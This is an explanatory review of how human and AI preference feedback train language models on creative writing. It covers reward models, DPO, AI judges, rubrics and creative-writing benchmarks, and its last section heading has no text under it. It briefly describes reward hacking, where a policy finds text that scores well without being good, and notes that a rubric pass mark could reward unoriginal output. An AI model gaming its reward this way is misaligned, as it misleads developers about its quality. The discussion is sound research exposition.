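# Human preference feedback and AI feedback for training models on creative tasks

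## What are human feedback and AI feedback, and why are creative tasks a hard case?

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but doesn't particularly steer it towards good stories over bad ones, since the training text contains plenty of both. In post-training, developers adjust the model towards outputs that people want. Much of this stage uses feedback. A person or a program judges the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely.

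Human feedback consists of judgements, votes, edits or critiques from people, and training on it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AI feedback consists of judgements, scores or critiques from a language model, and training on it is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to problems whose goal is hard to specify, where people can tell a better result from a worse one but cannot write a formula for the difference. Stories, poems and jokes fit that description. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which presents a benchmark of writing preferences in English and Chinese, reports that writing tasks of all kinds, from fiction to persuasive essays, make up over 40% of interactions with language models.

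### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a model in training, which researchers call the policy, is given the prompt "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper on the night before a machine takes over the lamp." It answers with a story because it has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate good responses. It draws each token at random from learned probabilities, so two runs give two different stories. In story A, the keeper spends the night teaching the installer the names of the local boats, and in story B, he wrecks the machine. A reader sees both and picks A. The prompt, the chosen story and the rejected story make up a preference pair.

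People find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal one from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes an eight-step scale that runs from "A is far better" to "B is far better" and has no option for a tie, though developers commonly reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The label is only relative, so a pair of dull lighthouse stories can get the same label as a pair of excellent ones.

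One pick teaches a model very little, so developers collect thousands and use them to train a reward model: a model that learns from preference pairs to score or rank outputs. In its standard form it is a language model whose final layer produces a single number in place of a next token. It takes in the prompt and one story and returns a score. Nobody ever supplies the right score. Training requires only that the scores account for the picks, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

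$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a reader prefers A to B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. The logistic function, $\sigma$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

During training, the reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the reader's actual pick. If A leads by 1 and the reader picks A, the loss is about 0.31, and the update pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the reader picks B, the loss is about 1.31, and the update pushes the scores the other way nearly three times as strongly. Over many pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict readers' choices. Only the differences between scores matter, as Liu and colleagues stress, so adding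 10 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 4 therefore means that readers would probably prefer the story to one that scored 3 on the same prompt, not that the story is good.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes stories for many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring stories more probable and those of low-scoring stories less probable. The updated policy then writes new stories, and the cycle repeats. The reward model replaces readers throughout this loop, even for kinds of story that were absent from its training pairs. With enough optimisation, the policy can find text that scores well without being good, a problem called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

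The common safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this step, called the reference model, and train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the story, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen copy. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures on a logarithmic scale how much more probable the policy makes its own outputs than the frozen copy does. In effect each story hands back part of its reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a story that the policy has become 150 times as likely to write loses about 0.5 points.

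The policy that solves this problem exactly writes each story with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose two stories were equally likely under the starting model and their scores differ by 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained policy would write the better-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets a modest difference in score change what the model writes much more. The formula also multiplies by the starting model's probability, so a story that model would almost never have written remains rare unless its score is very high.

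The same formula opens a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. If the best policy follows from the reward, one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy: $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the prompt term cancels, because A and B answer the same prompt. What remains is

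$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B|x)}\right)$$

which contains no reward model at all. DPO trains the policy directly to make the recorded picks probable under this formula. In the lighthouse case it raises the probability of story A relative to the frozen copy and lowers that of story B, with a larger step when the policy currently ranks the two the wrong way round. The drift penalty survives inside the formula as $\beta$.

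DPO is popular with small research groups because it needs less computing and a much simpler training setup. But the policy learns only from stories already in the dataset, which other models may have written, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on scores for its own current stories. Liu and colleagues judge that a separate reward model can work better when preference data are scarce or the Bradley-Terry assumptions fit badly.

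### Where the judgements come from

The reader who picked story A could be any of several kinds of person, and could have done something other than pick.

- Crowd choices come from paid non-specialists who compare two outputs.
- Expert choices come from professional writers, editors or comedians who make the same comparison, or who grade each piece against a set of criteria.
- Votes come from readers on a public site who had no training purpose in mind, and researchers turn the counts into pairs afterwards.
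- Edits come from people who rewrite a draft, so that the revised text can serve as the chosen output and the draft as the rejected one.
- Critiques are comments in words that say what is wrong with a draft or how to improve it.

Turning readers' votes into usable preference pairs can take a lot of filtering. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) gathered stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in answer to shared prompts. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvote counts were within 25% of each other. They kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the later one, because an older story has had longer to collect votes. Longer stories still won about 65% of the time, so the team removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The team also asked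 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain to compare new machine-written stories that the team's reward model had ranked best and worst.

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores outputs, with or without special training for the task. The simplest kind needs only a prompt containing instructions, the original request and two candidate outputs. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt that tells the judge to disregard the order and length of the answers, which suggests that judges don't reliably do so unprompted. Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one output to another with the probability that a model does, while leaving the rest of the pipeline unchanged. How well this works depends on how closely the model's preferences match people's. An early comparison by Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback could match human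 feedback on summarisation and dialogue, which are more bounded tasks than fiction.

An AI judge can take the reader's place at three points. One is before training starts, when it can label pairs. For *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) assembled about 100,000 story pairs to train a reward model. Some 6,000 are based on readership figures from a Chinese literary site. In about 30,000, a language model rewrote a human story to make it worse, for instance by changing only the ending, and the original counts as the better one. In about 10,000 more, two models continued a human story, but only one could see how the human author had continued it. That leaves more than half of the collection to the simplest method, in which a language model writes two stories and another picks one. The rewritten and continued pairs don't fit either definition of feedback neatly, because nobody compared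 most of those texts. Their labels are based on an assumption about which version ought to be better, which the team checked on 20 samples of each kind.

An AI judge can also score outputs during reinforcement learning. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a judge that reads two responses to a writing prompt and scores each from 0 to 10, and the policy trains on those scores. This judge is a generative reward model, which gives its verdict as text, sometimes after written reasoning. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) argues for this design in storytelling because a bare score or preference doesn't explain why one story is better, and a written explanation can provide richer guidance for training.

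The third job is to write critiques. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) uses a written list of principles. The model drafts a response, criticises it against one principle, and revises it, often several times. Developers then fine-tune the model on the final revisions. A second phase uses AI labels on pairs, as above. Anthropic wrote its principles for honesty and harmlessness, but the procedure could equally use a principle such as "the ending should follow from what the keeper wants".

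A reward model is software, but its signal is human in origin if it was trained on readers' choices, and AI feedback if a language model labelled its training pairs. Some datasets mix the two kinds of feedback within a single label. For their test set, Xia and colleagues had four language models rank the candidate stories for each prompt and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the average agreement was below 0.6, people ranked the stories themselves. If it was above 0.6, the models' majority ranking was used, subject to a human check.

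### Why nobody can check a story

For mathematics and code, developers often don't need readers or judges to score a model's output. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. Training on these signals is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The reward is seldom in doubt, but Liu and colleagues find a difficulty in the search for correct solutions. These are rare for hard problems, so the policy may go a long time without a reward.

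A story has no known solution to compare it with. Older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a reference text, so on the lighthouse prompt they would give story B a lower score for not resembling story A. Some features of a story can still be checked. *RLMR* (2025) splits the reward for creative writing between two models. One checks for violations of word limits, formatting and content rules. The other, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on human-annotated pairs, scores expression, emotional depth and originality. The first model can verify that the lighthouse story is 500 words long, but the second has to assess whether the ending works using only what it learned from its training pairs.

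Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge uses to score an output, can blur this distinction. Lambert gives an example rubric for a prompt requesting five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition. One item requires exactly five artefacts. Another, also tagged "hard rule", requires the response to convey a sense of intrigue. A judge can check the first item by counting, but the second still calls for the same kind of subjective judgement as the original task, on a narrower question.

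Detecting errors does not seem to be enough to identify good stories. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs closely and found that bad grammar and incoherence occasionally appeared in the losing stories but did not generally distinguish them from the winners. Many losing stories were dry or emotionally flat, while the winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. Fifty pairs from one forum whose users like punchlines are thin evidence, but *Beyond Correctness* provides further support from much broader tests. It concludes that current preference training mainly teaches reward models to detect errors and does much less to help them recognise creative quality.

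Creative prompts have many right answers, which would be a difficulty even for a perfect judge. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote rhyming couplets that end on "love and grace". The other rhymed every second line and based its cheerfulness on the goldfish's supposed three-second memory. He prints both and asks which is better, and sensible readers could prefer either. But a preference pair must have a winner, and training then lowers the probability of the other poem, which may have nothing wrong with it.

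Readers have different tastes, but the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent those differences. Suppose 73 of 100 readers always prefer story A and 27 always prefer story B. The best-fitting gap between the stories' scores is 1, the same as if all 100 readers were nearly indifferent and each picked A 73% of the time. The policy receives the same signal in both cases, although in the first, training will work against the firm taste of a quarter of the audience. Liu and colleagues note that the standard model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, and that a common fix gives each annotator a reliability score. That fix suits tasks where dissenters are careless or underinformed, but the 27 readers who prefer story B may be neither.

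Originality is another difficulty. Repetition weakens a twist ending, but it doesn't make a proof less correct. Fein and colleagues take novelty and value from creativity research as two basic criteria for a creative product, and novelty depends on what readers have met before as well as on the text. The standard reward model scores one prompt and one story at a time. If the policy learns to make the keeper a ghost, the hundredth story with that twist scores as well as the first.

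Taste is not arbitrary, so creative work still offers a signal to learn from. Fein and colleagues cite psychological work from 1982 in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose, and note that creative writing programmes at different universities assign much the same books. The rankings are stronger evidence than the syllabi, which might reflect teachers copying one another as much as independent judgement. A reward model also could learn nothing from preference pairs if readers' choices had no pattern. But creative work lacks an independent check on the reward model. If the model misjudges a story, the correction has to come from another reader or another model, whereas a verifier can overrule its judgement of a proof.

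## How is AI feedback used to train creative writing, and what has it gained?

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was the first attempt at reinforcement learning from a language model's preferences. Its reward model learned from both human and AI labels, and the resulting assistant did better than one trained only with supervised fine-tuning. But Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that Anthropic had not compared the two kinds of feedback directly, so it was still unclear whether AI labels could replace human ones.

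Researchers at Google compared human and AI feedback on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and replying harmlessly. For each task, they trained two reward models on the same pairs of outputs, one using the original human labels and the other using labels from PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose language model. PaLM 2 Large first wrote out its reasons, and the team then took the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the label, so a close call could be labelled 60/40. The order of the two outputs affected the answer, so the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

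Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained with AI feedback to those of a supervised baseline 71% of the time, and summaries from the model trained with human feedback 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the rates were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the AI-feedback model 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue, neither significantly different from a tie. On the third task, they judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the baseline. The team also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

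These tasks were summarisation and dialogue, so the result doesn't settle the question for creative writing. The team also tested both kinds of feedback on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which, like LitBench, draws on Reddit users' votes. Neither kind meaningfully improved on the baseline there once the team had corrected for length.

### Training a reward model on AI-selected pairs

The simplest way to use AI feedback in creative writing is to keep the usual training pipeline but have an AI, rather than people, pick the better text. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this for Chinese greetings, the short messages of good wishes that people send at Spring Festival or when a friend buys a car. The model it trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters and is much cheaper to run than the leading models.

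A single AI judge can be biased or unstable, so the team divided the job among several agents, meaning language models with different instructions. Each candidate greeting goes through four steps:

1. A retrieval agent fetches similar requests with good greetings, to show what standard to expect.
2. A positive agent lists only the greeting's strengths, and a negative agent lists only its weaknesses.
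3. A judge agent weighs the two lists and gives a verdict.
4. A reflection agent checks the reasoning and can overturn the verdict.

One request was for a greeting to someone facing surgery, and the candidate response wished them an operation as gentle as a spring breeze. The positive agent listed this as a poetic image, while the negative agent objected that it trivialized a serious procedure and might make the recipient uncomfortable.

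The system's accuracy depended on having both a positive and a negative agent in the debate. In a test on 2,000 greetings, half of them popular with users and half unpopular, the full system sorted 87.6% correctly. It recognised only 7.4% of the good greetings without the positive agent, and approved nearly everything without the negative one.

The agents produced 7,896 preference pairs from 10,000 user requests, and these pairs were used to train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Human taste still had some influence on the labels, since the retrieval agent drew on 23,442 greetings that the team had selected because users often clicked on and copied them.

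*From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) creates preference pairs by removing requirements from a prompt, so no judge has to compare the stories. Suppose the lighthouse prompt also asks for a storm, a first-person narrator and fewer than 500 words. One story answers the full prompt, and another answers a version without the storm and the word limit. The first story counts as better because the model that wrote the second was not given two of the requirements. A reward model with 7 billion parameters then learns from many such pairs. The published paper calls its training method WRL and its benchmark W²Bench.

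These labels seem accurate for what they measure. Three annotators ranked sets of outputs by how well they met the requirements, and their rankings almost matched the constructed order, with a correlation of 95.7 out of 100. But the method measures only how well a story follows the prompt. If two stories both contain the storm, the narrator and the right number of words, the training pairs don't indicate which is better.

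### Scoring against written principles or a rubric

A separate reward model can also go "stale", as Lee and colleagues put it. It learns from text that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's outputs grow less like that text. Developers can retrain the reward model periodically, but this takes time.

The alternative is to have a general-purpose language model score every output while the policy trains. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10, and the reward is an average over the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each:

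$$s(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i|y,x)$$

If a judge puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the score is 7.5, which the team then rescales to between −1 and 1. Averaging separates outputs that would both have received a 7 as a whole number. On summarisation, people preferred a policy trained this way over one trained through a reward model 60% of the time. Both policies relied on a judge of the same small size.

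AI feedback on creative writing depends heavily on the criteria in the judge's instructions. A rubric reward is usually a weighted sum, $r = \sum_k w_k s_k$, where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. The weights can matter as much as the criteria. Wei and colleagues wrote a rubric for their human evaluators to score greetings, with weights of 30% for language quality, 30% for creativity, 15% each for emotional resonance and cultural appropriateness, and 10% for richness of content. Each criterion gets 1, 2 or 3 points, and a greeting is acceptable if its weighted total is at least 2. A greeting with 3 for language, 1 for creativity and 2 for everything else totals exactly 2, so it passes despite the lowest possible creativity score. The team used this rubric for evaluation, but a policy trained on the same pass mark could earn full reward for correct and unoriginal greetings.

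Their training judge gets its principles in a different way. Two language models work them out through a contest:

- The generator writes bad greetings that are supposed to pass as good ones. Its first instructions might tell it to include a phrase that sounds slightly dated.
- The detector labels greetings as good or bad. Its first instructions tell it to look for sincere feeling and to mark down stock politeness.

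The system revises the generator's instructions to make the faults subtler when the detector catches a bad greeting, and revises the detector's instructions when it misses one. A third model, the reflector, compares the detector's verdicts with known labels and writes advice based on its mistakes. This keeps the detector from learning to spot only the generator's faults. The process produces a better prompt for the judge. During policy training, the judge uses that prompt to score each greeting 1 or 0, and the score is the reward.

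Commercial developers also use rubrics for open-ended tasks. Moonshot AI's technical report on its Kimi K2 model (2025) describes a stage in which the model compares its own outputs against rubrics when no program can check the answer.

### Comparing drafts and giving reasons

The third design is a generative reward model that reads two drafts, writes an analysis of both and then picks the better one. The model in *Rewarding Creativity* compares two continuations of a story, given the characters, the plot so far and an outline of what should come next. Its training data started as more than 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, who recorded which continuation they preferred but not why. To add reasons, the team had Gemini-2.5-Pro, a strong commercial model from Google, analyse each pair in both orders, and kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About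 1,400 pairs met this test. On the other roughly two thirds of the original pairs, Gemini either disagreed with the screenwriter or changed its verdict when the order changed.

The judge first learned to imitate the surviving analyses. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, earning +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This stage used the leftover screenwriter pairs plus new pairs on which several commercial models agreed whichever text came first. A confident mistake counted three times as much as a confident correct verdict, so that easy pairs would not dominate training. The labels are therefore partly human and partly AI, but the proportions are unclear because the paper's appendix attributes the preference data to language models and gives the screenwriters a much smaller role than the main text does.

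*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author as the greetings study, adds a step before the comparison in which a model writes criteria for the specific prompt. For a friend's daughter's wedding, these were emotional resonance, originality, brevity, cultural fit and beauty of language. A scary story might call for atmosphere and a plot twist. The judge then picks the draft that better meets the criteria. It learned to do this from about 43,000 LitBench pairs and about 6,000 pairs from the greetings study.

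All four studies train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several drafts for one prompt, and GRPO needs a numerical reward for each, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two drafts. *Rewarding Creativity* solves this by choosing one draft at random as a pivot and having the judge compare every other draft with it. A draft gets +1 if it wins and −1 if it loses, and the pivot gets 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each draft's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that draft.

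Suppose the policy writes four versions of the lighthouse story and the judge would rank them 1, 2, 3, 4. The table shows what happens with two pivots.

| Draft | Reward if draft 2 is the pivot | Advantage | Reward if draft 1 is the pivot | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | +1 | +1.51 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.30 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 4 (worst) | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |

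Draft 2 becomes more probable with one pivot and less probable with the other, even though its text is the same. This noise should largely average out over thousands of prompts, and using a pivot saves a lot of computing. Four drafts need three comparisons instead of the six needed to compare every pair, and eight drafts need seven instead of 28.

Under GRPO, a policy learns nothing from a prompt if every draft in the group gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. This can happen often when a judge gives only a pass or a fail. If 95% of a policy's greetings pass, independently of one another, about 81% of groups of four will consist entirely of passes. A pairwise judge always picks a winner, so the policy still gets a training signal, though some of the differences rewarded may be trivial.

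In *UniCreative*, a judge compares each draft with its own randomly chosen opponent from the group, and the draft gets +2 for a win or −2 for a loss. A short piece then loses 5 points if the policy wrote an outline first, a long piece loses 5 if it didn't, and either can lose up to 5 more for being the wrong length. These penalties can outweigh the judge's decision. For example, a poem that wins after an outline scores 2 − 5 = −3, which is lower than the −2 for a losing poem with no outline.

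### Gains according to people and according to AI judges

The table gives each study's main result and separates human from AI evaluations. WritingBench, which appears in two rows, is a set of writing tasks in six domains. A language model trained as a critic scores the answers, and both papers convert the scores to a 100-point scale.

| Study | Policy size (parameters) | Source of the reward | Gain measured by people | Gain measured by AI judges |
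|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, greetings | 7 billion | AI judge with an optimised prompt | Acceptable greetings rose from 57.6% to 95.0% for common occasions, and from 53.8% to 92.4% for others | From 56.0% to 96.6%, and from 52.8% to 93.4%, according to the training judge |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | 72 billion | Judge trained on labels from screenwriters and language models | 72.4% wins and 17.5% losses against the supervised baseline | None reported |
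| Wei and colleagues, *UniCreative* | 1.7 to 8 billion | Judge trained on Reddit votes and AI-selected greetings | None reported | WritingBench from 77.1 to 82.4 for the largest model; literature and art from 73.7 to 80.8 |
| Ren and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion | Reward model trained on dropped requirements | None reported | WritingBench from 57.0 to 64.4 for a 7-billion model; literature and art from 53.0 to 59.0 |

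The greetings study provides the best evidence that people can also see the gains measured by an AI judge. Its 22 human evaluators, employees and interns who worked separately from the research team, found almost as large an improvement as the one measured by the judge used to train the policy. But supervised fine-tuning alone had already raised the human evaluators' figures to 90.0% and 86.2%, so training with the judge added only five or six percentage points over fine-tuning. The judge-trained policy did, however, reach its level without the fine-tuning step.

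The evaluators' separate creativity scores show a bigger difference between the two AI-feedback designs. On the 3-point scale, the fine-tuned model averaged 2.37. Adding the reward model trained on AI-selected pairs raised this to only 2.42, while the policy trained directly by the judge reached 2.65. The paper's conclusion that the judge is the better source of reward holds for the best version of each design. Without supervised fine-tuning first, training with the reward model did not converge. With it, however, the reward model did slightly better than the judge, at 94.6% against 93.0% on common occasions. Greetings are also short and rely heavily on stock phrases, so these results are weak evidence about stories of several pages.

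*Rewarding Creativity* has the most relevant human evidence on fiction. Annotators compared stories written for 300 new prompts. The trained policy beat its own baseline, and it won 59.1% of comparisons with Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 25.4%. The win over Gemini can't be attributed to feedback alone, because the policy had also trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and on excerpts from published novels. A better-controlled test kept the training method but replaced the generative judge with a conventional reward model. People preferred the full system's stories 62.7% of the time, which suggests that a judge gives a more useful reward when it writes out its reasons. The annotators were also meant to rate creativity, coherence and engagement separately, but the paper reports only overall win rates.

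The four teams' results show that rewards built wholly or partly from AI feedback can improve greetings and stories, as judged by human readers. None of the teams trained a comparable policy on human labels alone, so the results don't show whether the same effort spent on human labels would have done better. Lee and colleagues answered that question for summaries and dialogue.

The evidence from *UniCreative* is weaker because no person rated the finished writing. Its abstract reports close agreement between the judge and "expert evaluations", but according to the appendix, these came from commercial language models. The largest model's success rate on greetings rose from 68.0% to 93.6%, as scored by the AI judge from the earlier greetings study. Part of that increase may come from a change of format, since *UniCreative* attributes the baseline's low score to forced planning, which the trained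 model had learned to skip. The team also generated some of its training prompts with WritingBench's method, so that benchmark was probably quite close to the training material.

When Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with an ordinary AI judge that had no special training, its WritingBench score rose from 57.0 to 62.1. The same policy reached 64.4 with their own reward model, so about two thirds of the gain was available without their new training data. The method helped some models much less. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gained only 1.5 points overall and 1.0 in literature and art.

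Their results give another reason for caution about AI-only evaluation. Supervised fine-tuning raised the policy's WritingBench score from 57.0 to 59.4, but its win rate on Arena-Write, a second set of writing tasks, fell from 21.5% to 16.5%. The paper treats higher Arena-Write win rates as a sign of better alignment with human preferences, yet its printed evaluation prompt is addressed to an AI judge. The paper has no human ratings of the policy's writing that could settle whether fine-tuning made it better or worse.

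## How well do AI judges match human judgement of creative work?

An AI judge can stand in for readers during training only if it tends to pick the work they prefer. Researchers usually measure this agreement by showing the judge texts that people have already compared and counting how often it picks the one people chose. For creative writing, published agreement rates run from about 50%, the rate expected by chance, to more than 80%. Most of these figures come from three benchmarks (fixed sets of test items) that differ in whose choices they record and how hard the judge's task is.

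### Three benchmarks and their scores

LitBench tests judges on pairs of human-written stories that Fein and colleagues labelled by Reddit votes and balanced for length, so guessing or always picking the longer story scores about 50%. The best judge without special training was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 73%. Several other large models scored around 70%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 58%. The team also trained reward models on LitBench's 43,827 training pairs, and the best of these reached 78% with only 8 billion parameters. Filtering mattered more than quantity. A 1-billion-parameter reward model did worse when the team trained it on 395,000 or 1.03 million less carefully filtered pairs, levelling off at between 65% and 70%.

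People wrote all of those stories, but a reward model has to judge machine-written text when it trains a policy. The team had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, 64 per prompt, then scored them with its reward model and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt. The 46 crowd workers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs. The reward model's result is modest, because the best and worst of 64 stories ought to be easy to tell apart. But the 57% can't be compared directly with the 78%, because a Reddit score combines many readers' votes and the 57% appears to count individual choices. If every pair split its readers 58 to 42, a majority of 11 readers would choose the higher-scoring story about 71% of the time.

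WritingPreferenceBench, introduced in *Beyond Correctness*, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of machine-written texts in 51 categories, from poems and scripts to product manuals. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every prompt, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative). A pair was included if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. Guessing would score 50%. Fourteen general-purpose language models averaged 53.9%, and four scalar reward models, the standard kind that returns a single number, averaged 52.7%.

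StoryRMB asks the judge to find the best of four stories, so guessing scores 25%. Its 1,133 sets got their labels in three ways, according to Xia and colleagues:

- In 509 sets, one story is by a Reddit user and three are by language models. The team presumed that the human story was the best, and annotators only had to confirm it.
- In 394 sets, language models wrote all four stories and the label comes from the AI judges' ranking, which stood if the person checking it could not decide.
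- In 230 sets, people ranked the stories themselves because the AI judges disagreed.

The best existing judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 66.3%. Several reward models scored below 25%, worse than random guessing. StoryReward, which the team trained on its own story pairs, reached 75.0%.

| Benchmark | What the judge compares | Who supplied the labels | Score from guessing | Judges without special training | After training on similar data |
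|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Two human-written stories | Reddit voters | 50% | 73% (best) | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Two machine-written texts | Trained annotators | 50% | 53.9% (average), 68.7% (best, English) | Not tested |
| StoryRMB | Four stories, at most one by a person | AI judges and student annotators | 25% | 66.3% (best) | 75.0% |

### Why the scores differ so much

The number of options makes StoryRMB look harder than it is. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to four stories: if the best one leads each of the others by a score of $d$, the judge picks it with probability $e^d/(e^d+3)$. Solving for $d$ and putting it back into the formula for two stories turns a four-way score $a$ into an equivalent score on pairs:

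$$\text{pairwise agreement} = \frac{3a}{1+2a}$$

If StoryRMB scores are converted to accuracy at choosing between two stories, guessing comes out at 50%, as it should, and GPT-4o's 66.3% becomes about 86%. The conversion is rough because it treats the three losing stories as equally good and every set as equally difficult. It still suggests that StoryRMB is easier than LitBench for a good judge, although the published StoryRMB score is lower.

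StoryRMB's labels may be one reason. People ranked only a fifth of the sets from scratch, and AI judges produced the first ranking in another third. When Xia and colleagues tested a popular evaluation method in which a language model scores each story, it picked the labelled winner in 94% of the sets written entirely by machines, but in only 54% of those that included a human story. Part of the 94% is probably AI judges agreeing with other AI judges. People asked to check a finished ranking may also be more likely to accept it than to arrive at the same ranking independently.

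LitBench measures how well a judge predicts the preferences of one known audience. LitBench tested several versions of the judges' instructions on 500 training pairs and kept the best one for each family of models. Three of the six versions printed in the appendix contain an explicit question about which story would get more Reddit votes. A model can do well by predicting the forum's taste, even if it would pick a different story when asked which is better. Some models may also have seen some of the stories in training. All the test stories date from 2023 or later, which rules out memorisation only for models whose training data end before then, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025.

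WritingPreferenceBench lacks several cues that make judging easier. Its automatic screen removed texts with obvious mistakes, and there is no single forum whose habits a judge could learn. The annotators still saw clear differences within the remaining pairs. In English, the winners averaged 2.9 on the four-point scale and the losers 1.6, roughly the difference between "creative" and something short of "competent". Some of that gap may be noise, since the team selected pairs that had a gap. With three annotators, two will often agree on a direction by chance, so the agreement rule filters out little of this noise.

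Scalar reward models scored 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench, while such models reach 95% on RewardBench, an older test. The paper attributes the drop to the missing cues, but the tasks also differ, since RewardBench mostly covers safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. The reward models' training is another likely cause, as one of the four learned to score mathematics and none was built for fiction. On LitBench, scalar reward models reached 78% after training on stories from the same forum. The low scores on WritingPreferenceBench are therefore better evidence of what these models had learned than of whether a single number can capture taste.

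*Beyond Correctness* describes the language-model judges as statistically indistinguishable from chance, which looks too strong given its own tables. On 1,200 English pairs, random guessing would score between about 47% and 53% nineteen times out of twenty. Nine of the fourteen judges scored above that range, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.7% and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro at 68.7%. The average is low because the other five did no better than guessing.

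The paper also stresses that accuracy varies widely by genre, from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures are for Chinese poetry, where all but one of the 21 models' scores are multiples of one eleventh. That category therefore seems to contain 11 pairs, although the paper states a minimum of 20, and the two extremes would be two and nine correct answers. English scriptwriting provides better evidence of a real weakness. It seems to have only 23 pairs, but 13 of the 14 language-model judges scored below 50% on them, so they shared a preference opposite to the annotators'.

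An AI judge can misjudge individual stories and still be useful for comparing models. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that AI ratings correlate highly with human ones when ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on single stories. Averaging over many stories cancels a lot of random error. Averaging helps training less, because each update depends on scores for individual drafts.

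### Do judges do better when they write out their reasons?

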